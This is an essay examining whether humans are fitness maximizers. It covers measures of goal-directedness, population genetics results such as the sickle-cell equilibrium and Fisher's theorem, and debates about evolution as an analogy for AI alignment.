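Perhaps we could skip the weights and directly measure how strongly someone's behaviour is directed towards fitness. Yudkowsky proposed such a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). We rank all possible outcomes by some preference and find the fraction that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The smaller the fraction, the harder it would be to do so well by chance. Optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. If only one in a million outcomes is at least as good, the optimization power is about 20 bits.

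We can apply this measure to the parent by ranking her possible weeks on fitness alone. As a baseline, suppose someone with no aims would divide the ten hours at random. With a weight of 0.8 on fitness, the parent spends 9.41 hours on it. Only one random division in 17 would do at least as well, so she scores about 4.1 bits. With a weight of 0.5 she scores 1 bit, and with 0.2 she scores less than a tenth of a bit.

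A strict maximizer spends all ten hours on fitness, but the score depends on how finely we divide the time. If only whole hours count, there are 11 possible divisions and the strict maximizer scores 3.5 bits. For the same person, counting in minutes gives 601 divisions and 9.2 bits, and counting in seconds gives 15.1 bits. Yudkowsky says that we won't be able to calculate exact figures for most real problems, and he treats the measure as an ideal to compare rougher methods with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of proposals, makes one of the choices that affect the score explicit. Its general setup includes a default distribution of outcomes, which is what one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some default action. For the parent, this default could be a random week or the week of an average woman of her age, and her score would depend on which we used.

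A bigger problem for our purpose is that bits measure results. A parent who wanted only fitness but gave it 9.41 hours because she miscalculated would also score 4.1 bits. If we rank lives by number of descendants, a rich man with many children he never wanted will score very well. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Another complained that the measure ignores how many attempts the agent needed.

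A commenter in that thread also objected that whether a result far better than chance is evidence of an optimizer depends on what an optimizer would have achieved. If any optimizer would produce at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though a random process would do so well only once in 1,024 tries. The same reasoning applies to someone who could easily have had a hundred children and had five. Five may be far more than a random way of living would have produced, but a strict maximizer would have had more.

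### A mouse and some cheese

A more recent measure is based on behaviour and quantifies how far an aim explains it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time.

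An observer who assumes no goal can only give each direction a probability of one half. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese considers every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect, and assumes at each level that the mouse's behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. A level of 80% predicts this mouse best. The mouse's score is how much assuming the goal raises the average logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what the mouse did. With natural logarithms, the average is −0.69 for the observer who assumes no goal and −0.50 for the one who assumes that the mouse wants cheese, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest score possible for a single choice between two options.

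Unlike the parent's weights, this measure doesn't depend on the choice of units. If we double the value of the cheese, the best-fitting level of competence makes the same predictions and the score stays at 0.19. But a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable from the position of the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could put a minus sign on such cases. Without it, a person who took every precaution against having descendants would score as just as goal-directed towards fitness as a person who took every opportunity to have them.

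Suppose the parent must choose each evening between fitness and music, with equal amounts at stake each time, and she chooses fitness on 80% of evenings. A weak chess program, always choosing between two moves, finds the better one 80% of the time. The parent's score for fitness and the program's score for winning are both 0.19. A parent who split her evenings equally would score zero for fitness, the same as if she had tossed a coin, even though she might care about fitness a great deal.

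The measure can separate the two cases if we guess what else the parent wants. Suppose she chooses music only when there is a good concert, which happens one evening in five. An observer who assumes that she values both fitness and good concerts can predict all her choices, and the score rises to 0.69. If the chess program's mistakes are random, no second aim will improve its score. MacDermott and colleagues provide a version of the measure that searches a class of possible aims for the most predictive one. The class must not be too broad because, as they point out, any system whose behaviour isn't random has the maximum score for the aim of doing exactly what it does, which is Sterelny's problem of empty models again.

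In one of their experiments, an agent on a 4-by-10 grid had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushed it off course. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured an optimal agent each time. As the goal became easier to reach, the agent's score for reaching it fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded, so success was weaker evidence of trying. Having two children in a society where most people end up with two is weak evidence for the same reason.

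The paper also contains a theorem that limits what we can learn about fitness from any score of this kind. Suppose an agent's choices can affect a distant target only through certain intermediate results, so that once we know those results, knowing the choices doesn't help us predict the target. Then the agent's score for the intermediate results is at least as high as its score for the target. A person affects her IGF only through the children that she and her relatives have and raise. She will therefore score at least as high for some aim concerning those children as she does for fitness, so we can't use the measure to show that she wants the fitness rather than the children.

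Such measures also may not detect anything in the agent itself. Yudkowsky remarked that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of people as having goals, because it could model our brains as it would the moving parts of a machine. If having a goal means that the goal helps somebody predict you, then whether you have one depends partly on who is predicting. The later *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) expresses this worry in its title. I think the worry matters less for the parent than for the mouse, since we can ask the parent what she wants and watch her reason about it.

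### Does it search?

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), a paper about trained AI systems, instead defines an optimizer by what goes on inside it. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. The weak chess program qualifies if it compares moves by an internal score, even if it loses every game. A system that produced excellent moves from a memorized table would not qualify, however many bits it scored.

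By this definition, people are optimizers of some things. Someone looking for a flat near a good school compares flats in her head by how far the children would have to walk. The parent with two aims is an optimizer too, if she compares possible weeks by the weighted sum. But to be optimizers of IGF, people would have to search for plans that score highly on IGF or on something equivalent, such as a properly weighted count of descendants and relatives' descendants, and hardly anyone seems to do that.

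A commenter on Tekofsky's essay asked for more than this. The commenter granted that an actual optimizer picks the best option, but proposed defining optimization for agents with limited abilities as an "ongoing, open-ended, creative, recursive, combinatorial search for further ways to greatly increase X". People will take an obvious chance to have another child, stop a rock from hitting the one they have, and lie awake worrying about dangers to their children. But they mostly don't think up new ways to increase their IGF.

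This describes well what most people lack, but it is a poor definition. The weak chess program fails it because its search covers only legal moves, not ways of distracting its opponent. The man with flawless motivation also fails it if he has little imagination. Creativity is an ability, and a bounded maximizer may lack it. The criterion is more useful as evidence about people who are clearly inventive elsewhere. If a woman has found three ingenious ways to pay less tax, a lack of ingenuity doesn't explain why she has never spent an afternoon working out how to have more descendants.

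### Is fear a limit or an aim?

So far we have assumed that we can distinguish what an agent wants from what it can do. Tekofsky counted fear among the limits on a person's options. If that is right, a woman who wants six children but is too frightened of childbirth to have more than one might be maximizing fitness as well as she can.

We can't reject this simply because the fear is in her head. Simon wrote that part of an organism's environment may lie "within the skin", such as its maximum speed and the limits on its ability to compute. We wouldn't say that a chess player who can see only four moves ahead has a second aim of not seeing five.

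But we can redescribe any rival aim as a limit, as we could with the couple's wish for sleep. Instead of giving the parent a weight of 0.5, somebody could say that she wants only fitness but can't spend more than five hours a week on it, and both descriptions fit what she does.

The two descriptions stop fitting equally well when her situation changes. Suppose each hour spent on fitness becomes twice as productive. The parent with two aims moves from five hours to eight, because each hour taken from music now adds more to fitness. A parent who can't spend more than five hours still spends five. Raising the stakes is therefore a fairly good way to distinguish them, and it works for fear too. A man who won't fly to a beach but will fly to his daughter's hospital bed was able to board the plane all along. He was weighing his fear against what the flight would bring. Some real limits stretch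 in an emergency, as when an exhausted parent finds the strength to carry a child another mile, so a single exception doesn't prove much. But if someone's fear gives way smoothly as the reward grows, they seem to be weighing it against the reward.

A second test is whether the parent, given what she wants now, would agree to have the supposed obstacle removed. If a pill abolished her love of music, she would give all ten hours to fitness, but this only shows that people who lose one of their two aims pursue the other. Her weighted sum is now 2.24. After the pill she would have the highest possible fitness and no music, which by her present weights is worth 1.58, so she refuses. If instead she wanted only fitness, and an unwelcome craving for music kept her from spending more than five hours on fitness, the pill would raise her fitness from 2.24 to 3.16, and she would gladly take it. Soares's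 offer of brain surgery has the same form, with the enjoyment of beauty in place of music.

The test works much less well for fear, the case Tekofsky needed it for. Someone who loses their love of music loses something they wanted, but someone who loses a fear of needles generally doesn't. A woman who wants only fitness would be happy to be rid of that fear, and so would a woman who wants some fitness and also a quiet life. Both would also welcome an anaesthetic that made childbirth painless. So we can't tell the two women apart by whether they accept such offers, and we would do better to see how their behaviour changes with the stakes.

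The remaining test is to tell the agent about a better method and see whether it switches. The reader who thought of the chess program suggested this one. Take a man who seems intent on having as many children as possible and who has unprotected sex with someone new every night. Tell him that donating to a sperm bank would produce far more babies. If he immediately gives up sex so as to have more to donate, the reader would call him a maximizer, though not a clever one. The reader doubted that the men people describe as maximizers would agree to that. (How actual donors behave is a matter for later.)

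Philosophers have long treated something close to switching methods as a mark of having a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, recounts how Ernest Nagel identified two such marks. *Plasticity* means that a system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and *persistence* means that it adjusts to disturbances and stays on course. A couple who try one fertility clinic after another clearly show both. We also need to know what the goal is, and an example from the philosopher Larry Wright shows how to find out. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water during the day, and experiments with artificial lights can establish that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it more likely that the movement helps them avoid predators. In either case,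 plankton under a lamp keep adjusting their depth to the light even when doing so no longer brings the benefit.

The better method should likewise separate fitness from the things that usually come with it. Suppose the couple learn of a harmless and effortless way to have ten more biological children, whom other people will raise well and whom they will never meet. If they want IGF at all, even as one aim among several, they have a reason to accept. If they want a child to bring up, the offer gives them nothing they want, and they may well find it upsetting. Now suppose they would also lose their home and friends by using the method. Partial optimizers of fitness might refuse because they care about those things too. Bounded maximizers would refuse only if they thought the loss would reduce their fitness by more than the ten children would increase it.

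An agent can also fail this test because it doesn't recognise the better method. Suppose a weak chess program scores positions by counting the pieces on each side, and we suggest giving up the queen to win ten moves later. The program will reject the suggestion, even though it aims to win, because losing the queen lowers its score. People may reject good advice about fitness for a similar reason, so the test is fair only to someone who understands the method and believes it works. If she agrees that it would give her more descendants but says she would still rather not use it, a lack of skill no longer explains her refusal.

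## The sickle-cell gene and the size of the human population: what natural selection maximizes

We could find out whether people want fitness by telling them about a better way to have descendants and watching what they do, but that is slow. Biology seems to offer a faster way. Several textbooks that Birch quotes assume that natural selection maximizes fitness. If it does, and it made us, then perhaps we must be fitness maximizers of some kind, even if it doesn't feel that way.

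This argument works only if selection produces organisms with the highest fitness available to them, and if we can infer an organism's aims from its fitness. Sickle-cell anaemia is a standard example of selection producing some organisms that are far less fit than they could be.

### A gene that stops at 10%

People inherit two copies of most genes, one from each parent. The two copies can be different versions, called alleles. One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects against malaria, but two copies cause severe anaemia.

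Suppose that in a region with a lot of malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have a fitness of 1. People with no copies have 0.9, because malaria kills some of them, and people with two copies have 0.1. These illustrative numbers measure surviving offspring relative to people with one copy. Suppose also that people choose their partners without regard to this gene.

When the sickle-cell allele is rare, it is nearly always paired with an ordinary copy. If it makes up 1% of all copies, the people carrying a given sickle-cell copy have an average fitness of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.991. For an ordinary copy, the average is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.901, so the sickle-cell allele spreads. As it spreads, more people inherit two copies of it. At 10%, the average for a sickle-cell copy has fallen to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the average for an ordinary copy has risen to 0.9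 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91. The two alleles now do equally well, so their frequencies stop changing.

At this point, 81% of individuals are conceived with no copies, 18% with one and 1% with two. The average fitness is 0.91, and any change in the allele's frequency would lower it. Yet 82% don't have the fittest genotype, which is one copy. Selection can't give everybody one copy, because when both parents have one, on average a quarter of their children have none and a quarter have two. If everybody in one generation had exactly one copy, the average fitness would drop from 1 to 0.75 in the next.

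Nobody chooses their genotype, so a person with anaemia could still be making the best of the options open to them. But genes also influence behaviour. Suppose one copy of an allele made people suitably bold, two copies made them reckless, and having no copies left them too timid, with the same three fitnesses as the sickle-cell genotypes. Selection would settle on a population in which 82% of people had a less fit temperament than the rest. So we can't infer that a behaviour is the fittest one available just because selection shaped it.

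### Four claims about maximizing

Birch distinguishes four claims that people make when they say that selection maximizes fitness. Each claim concerns either a population's average fitness or the fitness of each organism, and describes either where evolution stops or which way it moves. An organism's *phenotype* is its traits, including its behaviour.

| Label | Claim | In the sickle-cell model |
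|---|---|---|
| MAX-A | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its average fitness is at a peak | True: it stops at 0.91, the peak |
| MAX-B | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably raises average fitness | True: it rises from 0.90 to 0.91 as the allele spreads |
| MAX-C | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has its best feasible phenotype | False: 82% of individuals fall short |
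| MAX-D | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population towards everyone having that phenotype | False: if the allele starts at 50%, the share with the best genotype falls from 50% to 18% |

Birch argues that none of these claims entails any of the others. A claim about where evolution stops doesn't entail one about how it moves, because selection might be poor at moving populations towards the peaks even if they could stop nowhere else. The reverse doesn't follow either, because a population might go uphill whenever it moved and still stop halfway. The sickle-cell model shows that claims about the average don't entail claims about each organism. In the MAX-D example, average fitness rises from 0.75 to 0.91 while the best genotype becomes rarer.

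MAX-A and MAX-C contradict each other in this case if both are about the short run. Birch notes that they become compatible if MAX-C is about a much longer period. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before a more stable final one. Suppose a mutation produces an allele that protects against malaria and does no harm even when inherited from both parents. Its carriers have a fitness of 1 in a population that averages 0.91, so at first the allele becomes about 10% more common each generation, and the population leaves the equilibrium at 10%, which was only a temporary stop.

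But the mutation has to occur, and malaria has to remain common while the new allele spreads. Hammerstein describes the final stop but doesn't show that populations reliably reach it. People have changed their surroundings enormously within a few hundred generations, so even if our ancestors had reached a final stop as foragers, we would probably be between stops now.

Outside simple models, the claims about average fitness fail too. In 1964 Moran built a model with two genes in which selection alone lowers average fitness. This can happen because children inherit new combinations of their parents' genes, so a gene that helped a parent can harm the child who receives it. When an organism's fitness depends on how common its type is, a population can even settle where its average fitness is at a minimum.

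### What Fisher proved

People who think that selection always raises average fitness often cite R. A. Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection". Fisher showed that the rate of change in average fitness "ascribable to a change in gene frequency" equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. This is the part of the variation in fitness explained by adding up the average effects of people's alleles. A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that average fitness can never fall.

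The phrase "ascribable to a change in gene frequency" is an important qualification. In the earlier population, where half of all copies are sickle-cell copies, suppose we replace one ordinary copy in a randomly chosen person with a sickle-cell copy. Half the time, the person's other copy is ordinary, and fitness rises from 0.9 to 1. The other half of the time, it is a sickle-cell copy, and fitness falls from 1 to 0.1. The average effect is therefore −0.4.

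In one generation, selection reduces the allele's frequency from 50% to 36.7%. Since everyone has two copies of the gene, the average number of sickle-cell copies per person falls by 0.267. If each copy still had an effect of −0.4, this loss would raise average fitness by 0.107, which is the gain the theorem covers. The actual gain is only 0.089, because a sickle-cell copy does less harm on average as selection makes the allele rarer.

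The difference here is small, but it can cancel the whole gain. In *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, Lehmann and Rousset (2014) consider a population of constant size and define fitness as the number of descendants an individual has in the next generation. Average fitness is then exactly one in every generation, however strong selection is. The gain Fisher described still occurs, but fitter competitors offset it exactly. According to Birch, Fisher never regarded his theorem as a maximization principle.

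### Behaving as if

The claim that behavioural ecologists use most is that animals behave as if they were maximizing their inclusive fitness, and it is closest to MAX-C. Alan Grafen calls it the "individual as maximizing agent" analogy. The biologist lists what the animal could feasibly do, works out which option would give it the highest fitness, and predicts that the animal will choose it. Biologists who do this are betting that they can understand the evolution of a complex trait without knowing the genes involved, which are unknown for most traits in most species. Grafen named this bet the *phenotypic gambit*.

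Some evolutionary biologists apply the analogy to people. Their null hypothesis, which they keep until evidence counts against it, is that people behave as if inclusive fitness were their ultimate goal. They don't claim that people know this, intend it or fully achieve it. They think selection largely determined what people find pleasant or unpleasant, such as food, friendship and failure, and that people then decide for themselves how to get what they like. Because the hypothesis is only about behaviour, the parents of two children are evidence against it regardless of what they wanted.

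Grafen has tried to support the analogy by proving links between changes in gene frequency and optimal phenotypes, in models without mutation. The sickle-cell population, which stays at 10% without mutation, would be a counterexample if Grafen counted it as being at equilibrium. He doesn't, because he requires that selection favour no phenotype over the others at equilibrium, and at 10% it still favours resistance to malaria. But by the same definition, a population in which everybody has one copy is at equilibrium, even though average fitness drops to 0.75 in the next generation. Grafen concedes that there seems to be "an element of evasion" in this.

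There is a further difficulty about what organisms would be maximizing. One of the models that Lehmann and Rousset discuss shows the problem. Each individual sacrifices itself with some probability *z*, and those who survive have more offspring if their neighbour is an altruist. With illustrative numbers, an individual's expected number of offspring is

(1 − *z*)(1 + 5*y*)

where *y* is the neighbour's probability of self-sacrifice. Let the relatedness between neighbours be 1/2. If everyone has the same *z*, a slight increase costs an individual offspring at a rate of 1 + 5*z* and brings the neighbour offspring at a rate of 5(1 − *z*). By Hamilton's rule, *z* stops changing when the cost equals half the benefit, which happens at *z* = 0.2. Everyone then has 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 offspring on average. They would have 1.8 if everyone had a *z* of 0.4, but selection doesn't take them there.

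These individuals behave as if they were maximizing (1 − *z*)√(1 + 5*z*), which is highest at exactly *z* = 0.2. But this quantity is neither the individual's number of offspring nor that number plus half the neighbour's, and Lehmann and Rousset see no clear biological meaning in functions of this sort. If the cost and the benefit had added up instead of multiplying, the quantity would have been the benefit times relatedness, minus the cost, which is recognisable as inclusive fitness. Lehmann and Rousset think that effects rarely add up this way when organisms interact. Hamilton's calculation still gives the direction of selection, as it did here.

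Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, looked for a more general answer. They modelled a population divided into many patches, each with the same number of adults, whose offspring either stay or move to another patch. A strategy lasts if no rare mutant can invade, which depends on how fast the mutant gene would multiply while rare. That rate depends on how the gene's carriers fare over several generations, and they found no simple goal that individuals would in general appear to pursue.

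The result is clearer for weak selection, where the competing strategies differ only slightly in their effect on fitness. Individuals then behave as if they cared about their own material payoff, about what the group would get if everyone acted as they do, and about doing better than their neighbours. An observer might describe them as selfish, somewhat principled and competitive, and would have no particular reason to mention genes.

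Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, draws the pessimistic conclusion from this dispute that inclusive fitness either only approximates what individuals appear to maximize or indicates only the direction of selection. Levin and Grafen accept that other quantities, such as offspring number, predict gene frequencies correctly in a wider range of models, but they defend inclusive fitness as a practical framework without which they think social biology would be more or less impossible.

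Wild and West offer a more technical answer to the problem of Birch's two hunters, who catch more together than they would separately. They show that if selection is weak, crediting half of the net surplus to each partner still correctly predicts which behaviour will prevail. The approximation is therefore useful in more cases, though it is still an approximation. Birch seems right that the maximizing analogy is a good source of hypotheses about why a trait evolved, and that such a hypothesis shouldn't be treated as knowledge before the genetics are checked.

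None of this work suggests that selection produces strict maximizers. Even the most favourable results come from comparing an organism's behaviour with a limited set of alternatives, in circumstances that lasted long enough for selection to work. A strict maximizer would also take the best option in situations its ancestors never faced, such as a choice about contraception.

### More than ten thousand times the score of an ape

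Perhaps we should judge the human species as a whole rather than individual organisms, as Jacob Cannell does in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He measures success by something like the number of copies of the genes that define a species. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. Cannell says the exact measure doesn't matter because humans do extremely well on any reasonable one.

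He was replying to Soares's argument that humans invented condoms instead of calculating how to spread their genes. For Cannell, this criticizes one detail of a design and ignores how well the whole design performed. Many individuals fail to reproduce in any species, and selection depends on such failures. If human intelligence had really come apart from fitness, he argues, we would expect to find the remains of other species that became clever, lost interest in reproducing and died out. Archaeologists have found none. (What human numbers imply for AI is a separate question.)

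A commenter replied that there may be no such remains because intelligent species are rare, in which case the lack of remains would be little evidence of what usually happens to them. That seems fair, since we know of only one species with cities. But Cannell's central observation is true. There are billions of people, and our ancestors' drives were good enough to produce them.

The commenter TekhneMakre objected that headcount is the wrong measure, because selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes. TekhneMakre imagined a gene, A, whose carriers reproduce slightly more than others, though each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Carriers of another gene, B, reproduce slightly less than others, but each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly more.

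Suppose that each individual leaves one surviving offspring when neither gene is present, and that *p* is the fraction of the population with the gene in question.

| Gene | Offspring of a carrier | Offspring of a non-carrier | Offspring when everyone has the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05 − 0.1*p* | 1 − 0.1*p* | 0.95 |
| B | 0.95 + 0.1*p* | 1 + 0.1*p* | 1.05 |

Carriers of A leave 0.05 more offspring than non-carriers however common A is, so A spreads until everybody has it. The population then shrinks by 5% a generation and halves in about 14 generations. B would make the population grow by 5% a generation if everybody had it, but its carriers always leave fewer offspring than non-carriers, so selection removes it. If selection favoured larger populations as such, we would expect B to spread and A to disappear.

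Lehmann and Rousset confirm mathematically that this can happen. In Hamilton's own model, a selfish gene can spread while average fecundity falls, provided the gene mainly harms individuals who are not close relatives of the carrier. They point out that the same process can drive a population to extinction.

### Could selection among groups favour numbers?

One commenter objected to measuring success by relative frequency. A gene that cut a population from a million to ten, and ended up in all ten, would score as high as possible, though most people would call this an evolutionary failure. Another commenter held that evolution has no goal of avoiding extinction, because it is only the result of some things reproducing more than others. That is right about how selection works, since the gene would spread whether or not we judged the outcome a failure.

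Cannell's own answer to the two-gene example was that selection also acts on groups and species. A gene like A may do so well that the groups carrying it die out and groups without it take their place. He stressed that a species consists of many partly separate populations, so a harmful gene doesn't reach all of them at once. As evidence, he cited organisms' defences against genes that copy themselves at the organism's expense.

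Those defences are weak evidence for selection among groups. As a commenter observed, when a gene spreads at the expense of the other genes in the same body, any of those genes that can suppress it will become more common. Selection for relative frequency within a single population would therefore produce such defences too.

The division into local populations matters because neighbours in a small population are often related. By Hamilton's rule, A spreads if 0.05 − 0.1*r* is positive, where *r* is the average relatedness between a carrier and those it harms. If the harm fell entirely on full siblings, A would neither spread nor decline. If it fell on people as closely related as first cousins, A would still spread, because 0.05 − 0.0125 = 0.0375.

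The speed at which A would spread is another problem for Cannell's answer. In a well-mixed population, A would go from 1% to 99% in about 180 generations, or about 4,500 years at 25 years per generation. To prevent this, groups carrying A would have to die out and be replaced faster than the gene moved between groups. TekhneMakre held that most of the selection that shaped humans occurred within the gene pool, among genes competing for frequency. That is probably correct, although Cannell is right that species that leave more descendant species have also shaped what lives today.

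The two continued in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), in which Cannell compared species to corporations. He wrote that most innovation in a large corporation may come from internal competition, but that the corporation still mostly pursues profit. The comparison fails at an important point because a corporation has managers who can see the total profit and promote or dismiss people accordingly, whereas nobody adds up a species' numbers and removes the genes that reduce them.

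During the dialogue, TekhneMakre also gave up the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution. TekhneMakre came to think that evolution has no goals to be misaligned with, because it doesn't plan or care how the future turns out. The revised claim was that humans are "selection-misaligned", meaning that a process selected strongly for one thing and produced agents who pursue another. This is clearer, and it leaves the factual question of what people pursue.

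### What the numbers show about aims

We can't answer that question with Cannell's measure, and he nearly said so. In the dialogue he wrote that some individuals are strongly aligned with inclusive fitness and others not at all, and that a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly every individual in it is not. If so, a species can score high almost regardless of what its members want.

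One commenter suggested measuring success by total body mass, and noted that only cattle do better than humans by this measure. There are so many cattle because people like beef and milk, not because cows want there to be more of them.

People have also multiplied for reasons that have little to do with wanting descendants. TekhneMakre pointed out that humans develop technology for all sorts of purposes, and the resulting power lets more of them survive. A farmer who drains a swamp because he hates mosquitoes may save his neighbours' children from malaria. Almost anyone with long-term plans needs food, safety and health, so we would expect clever creatures with very different aims to become numerous for a while. Cannell objected that "for a while" assumes a forecast of decline, but the argument doesn't need that forecast. The growth so far is no better evidence that people want fitness than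 that they want to be warm and well fed.

He also made a more careful argument. For about 10,000 years, human brains have changed the world to suit human desires, and humanity's fitness was enormous by the end of that period, so any mismatch between those desires and fitness must have done little damage. This is a reasonable argument that human desires have not been disastrous for human numbers. It doesn't show that they were close to a desire for fitness, because it compares humanity with other apes or with extinction. To learn what people want, we have to compare what they did with what they could have done. The parents of two belong to a species with very high fitness, but they still chose not to have two more children. A comment titled *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date* accepts that human drives were good enough to produce billions of people and that most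 people spend some of their effort on things unrelated to fitness.

Population size is the wrong measure even for someone who wants IGF, because strangers' extra children don't increase that person's IGF. If every couple in a population raised four children, the population would double each generation, but the frequency of every gene would stay the same. Cannell quotes "be fruitful and multiply" as evidence that people consciously pursued something like IGF long before biologists defined it. The phrase does show that people have long valued large families, but it is advice for everybody, and if everybody follows it equally well, nobody's genes become more common relative to anyone else's.

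Relative frequency better describes what selection favours, but it too measures only a result. To tell whether people also aim at it, we would need to know whether they care about it when they have a choice.

Suppose a couple could choose between two worlds. In the first they raise three children while other couples average one, and in the second they raise four while other couples average six. The first is better if they want their genes to make up a larger share of the population, since that share triples there and falls by a third in the second, but the second is better if they want humanity to be numerous. Most parents would probably ask instead what life would be like for their own children in each world, and how many they could manage.

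## The taste for sugar: why people have many aims and not one

A woman who has just finished lunch buys a scoop of ice cream. She knows that she doesn't need the calories and that eating it won't bring her any descendants. If she wanted sweet things only as a means to fitness, this knowledge would put her off, but she enjoys the ice cream anyway. She wants its taste for its own sake, as she wants her children's health, her friends' good opinion and many other things. Selection favoured her ancestors by a single measure, fitness, so it seems odd that she has so many aims and that fitness may not be one of them.

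Yudkowsky explains in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* that ancestors who liked sugar ate more fruit when calories were scarce and left more children, until everyone had the genes for liking it. That history caused the taste, but people today inherit a sensor on the tongue and circuitry that makes them want more of whatever they have just eaten, and nothing in this mechanism refers to children. Yudkowsky compares it to a Phillips screwdriver, which doesn't change shape to fit a flat-slotted screw. He adds that nobody who deliberately aimed at inclusive genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. That goes a little too far, since a fitness maximizer might well eat one to please a prospective partner's family.

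He credits the idea to John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they wrote that an organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits". They were arguing against anthropologists who expected people to behave in ways that raise their fitness today.

### Does counting children test a claim about design?

These Darwinian anthropologists, many of whom followed the biologist Richard Alexander, studied whether customs such as marriage rules helped people reproduce. They claimed that people behave as if they were pursuing fitness, without supposing that people think about it. Alexander (1990) wrote that the goals people actually seek may be several steps removed from reproduction. Status may bring power, which may bring wealth, which may bring what a person needs to raise children. A person may have inherited a desire for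 status because it helped their ancestors reproduce, yet vehemently deny wanting to reproduce.

The anthropologist Donald Symons thought their method could not reveal how the mind works. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), he distinguishes adaptive traits, which raise fitness now, from adaptations, which selection built because they raised fitness in the past. The taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it is still adaptive.

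His main opponent was Paul Turke, who held that we can learn about the mechanisms of the mind by comparing people's reproductive success. They disagreed about a study of the Yanomamo, a people of the Amazon forest. According to Symons, Turke argued that if men with a reputation for fierceness have more children, this is evidence that striving for one is a facultative adaptation, an evolved response that appears only in certain conditions.

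Symons pointed out that the study, by Napoleon Chagnon, had measured killing rather than fierceness. It found that men who had killed had more children than men of the same age who had not. He argued that even a correlation between fierceness and number of children would fit almost any theory of the mind. Men might have a special drive to seem fierce, or they might copy successful neighbours and strive for whatever their culture admires. If Chagnon had found no correlation, he would hardly have concluded that men don't copy success. Symons also noted that such comparisons leave out men who have died, which is a serious omission when the trait being studied is a readiness to kill.

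An adaptation can be working and still be associated with having fewer children. If fever evolved to fight infection, it helps the people who have it, but those with the highest fevers may have fewer children than people who never fell ill. Conversely, people who step out of the way of oncoming trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but humans can't have evolved specifically to avoid trucks, because our ancestors never encountered them.

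Symons and Turke agreed that selection shaped the mind but disagreed about whether counting people's children today can test claims about what selection shaped it to do. The number of children people have depends both on how their minds work and on how closely their surroundings resemble those of the past. A researcher can attribute a habit that lowers fitness to new surroundings, while many different mechanisms could produce a habit that raises it.

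Symons seems right about people who live near supermarkets. His argument is weaker where life has changed less, because a habit that steadily lowered reproduction there would give some reason to doubt that selection had favoured it. He accepts that measuring reproduction can sometimes help, and objects mainly to treating it as better evidence than anything else. Sterelny suggests that models of fitness optimizers suit small foraging societies, while economists' models suit the larger, stratified societies that followed. Brown and Richerson (2014), in *Applying evolutionary theory to human behaviour*, were still comparing how human behavioural ecologists and evolutionary psychologists interpret maladaptive behaviour.

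Two cases favour Symons's side. The first is the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had only recently acquired tobacco and cannabis when an anthropologist studied them in the 1980s. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, which badly harmed their health. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back, eleven hours in all for a supply that lasted twelve. Men who smoked were poorer, and poorer men were less likely to obtain wives. Symons says that researchers of Turke's school would look for a hidden benefit to explain this, whereas he sees no reason to expect one. The correlations don't prove that smoking left anyone with fewer children, since poor men may be more likely to smoke. But it is hard to believe that these trips were the best use of the men's time for their fitness.

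The other case, from Tooby and Cosmides, concerns the Israeli kibbutzim, farming communities where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from early childhood. As adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to a mechanism that evolved to prevent incest by dampening sexual interest in anyone a person lived closely with in early childhood. Among our ancestors those companions were mostly siblings, but in the kibbutz the mechanism ruled out suitable partners. The young people presumably knew they were not siblings, yet this knowledge did not restore their interest. A bounded maximizer who had avoided a partner by mistake would have changed course on learning the truth.

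Turke also proposed that consciousness evolved to deal with new social conditions by letting people imagine the results of different actions. If its target were fitness, people would have something like a general planner for fitness, able to cope with tobacco and kibbutzim. Symons answered that no such planner could exist. A general instruction to maximize offspring would be like giving a chess program only the rule "win", which doesn't specify which piece to move.

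### Is Deep Blue only executing instructions?

The chess comparison shows less than Symons wanted. A program can't play chess with only the rule "win", but it can have winning as its aim and many methods for finding good moves. Similarly, a creature could have fitness as its only aim and many inherited and learned methods for pursuing it. Whether people are like this depends on how their methods relate to the aim.

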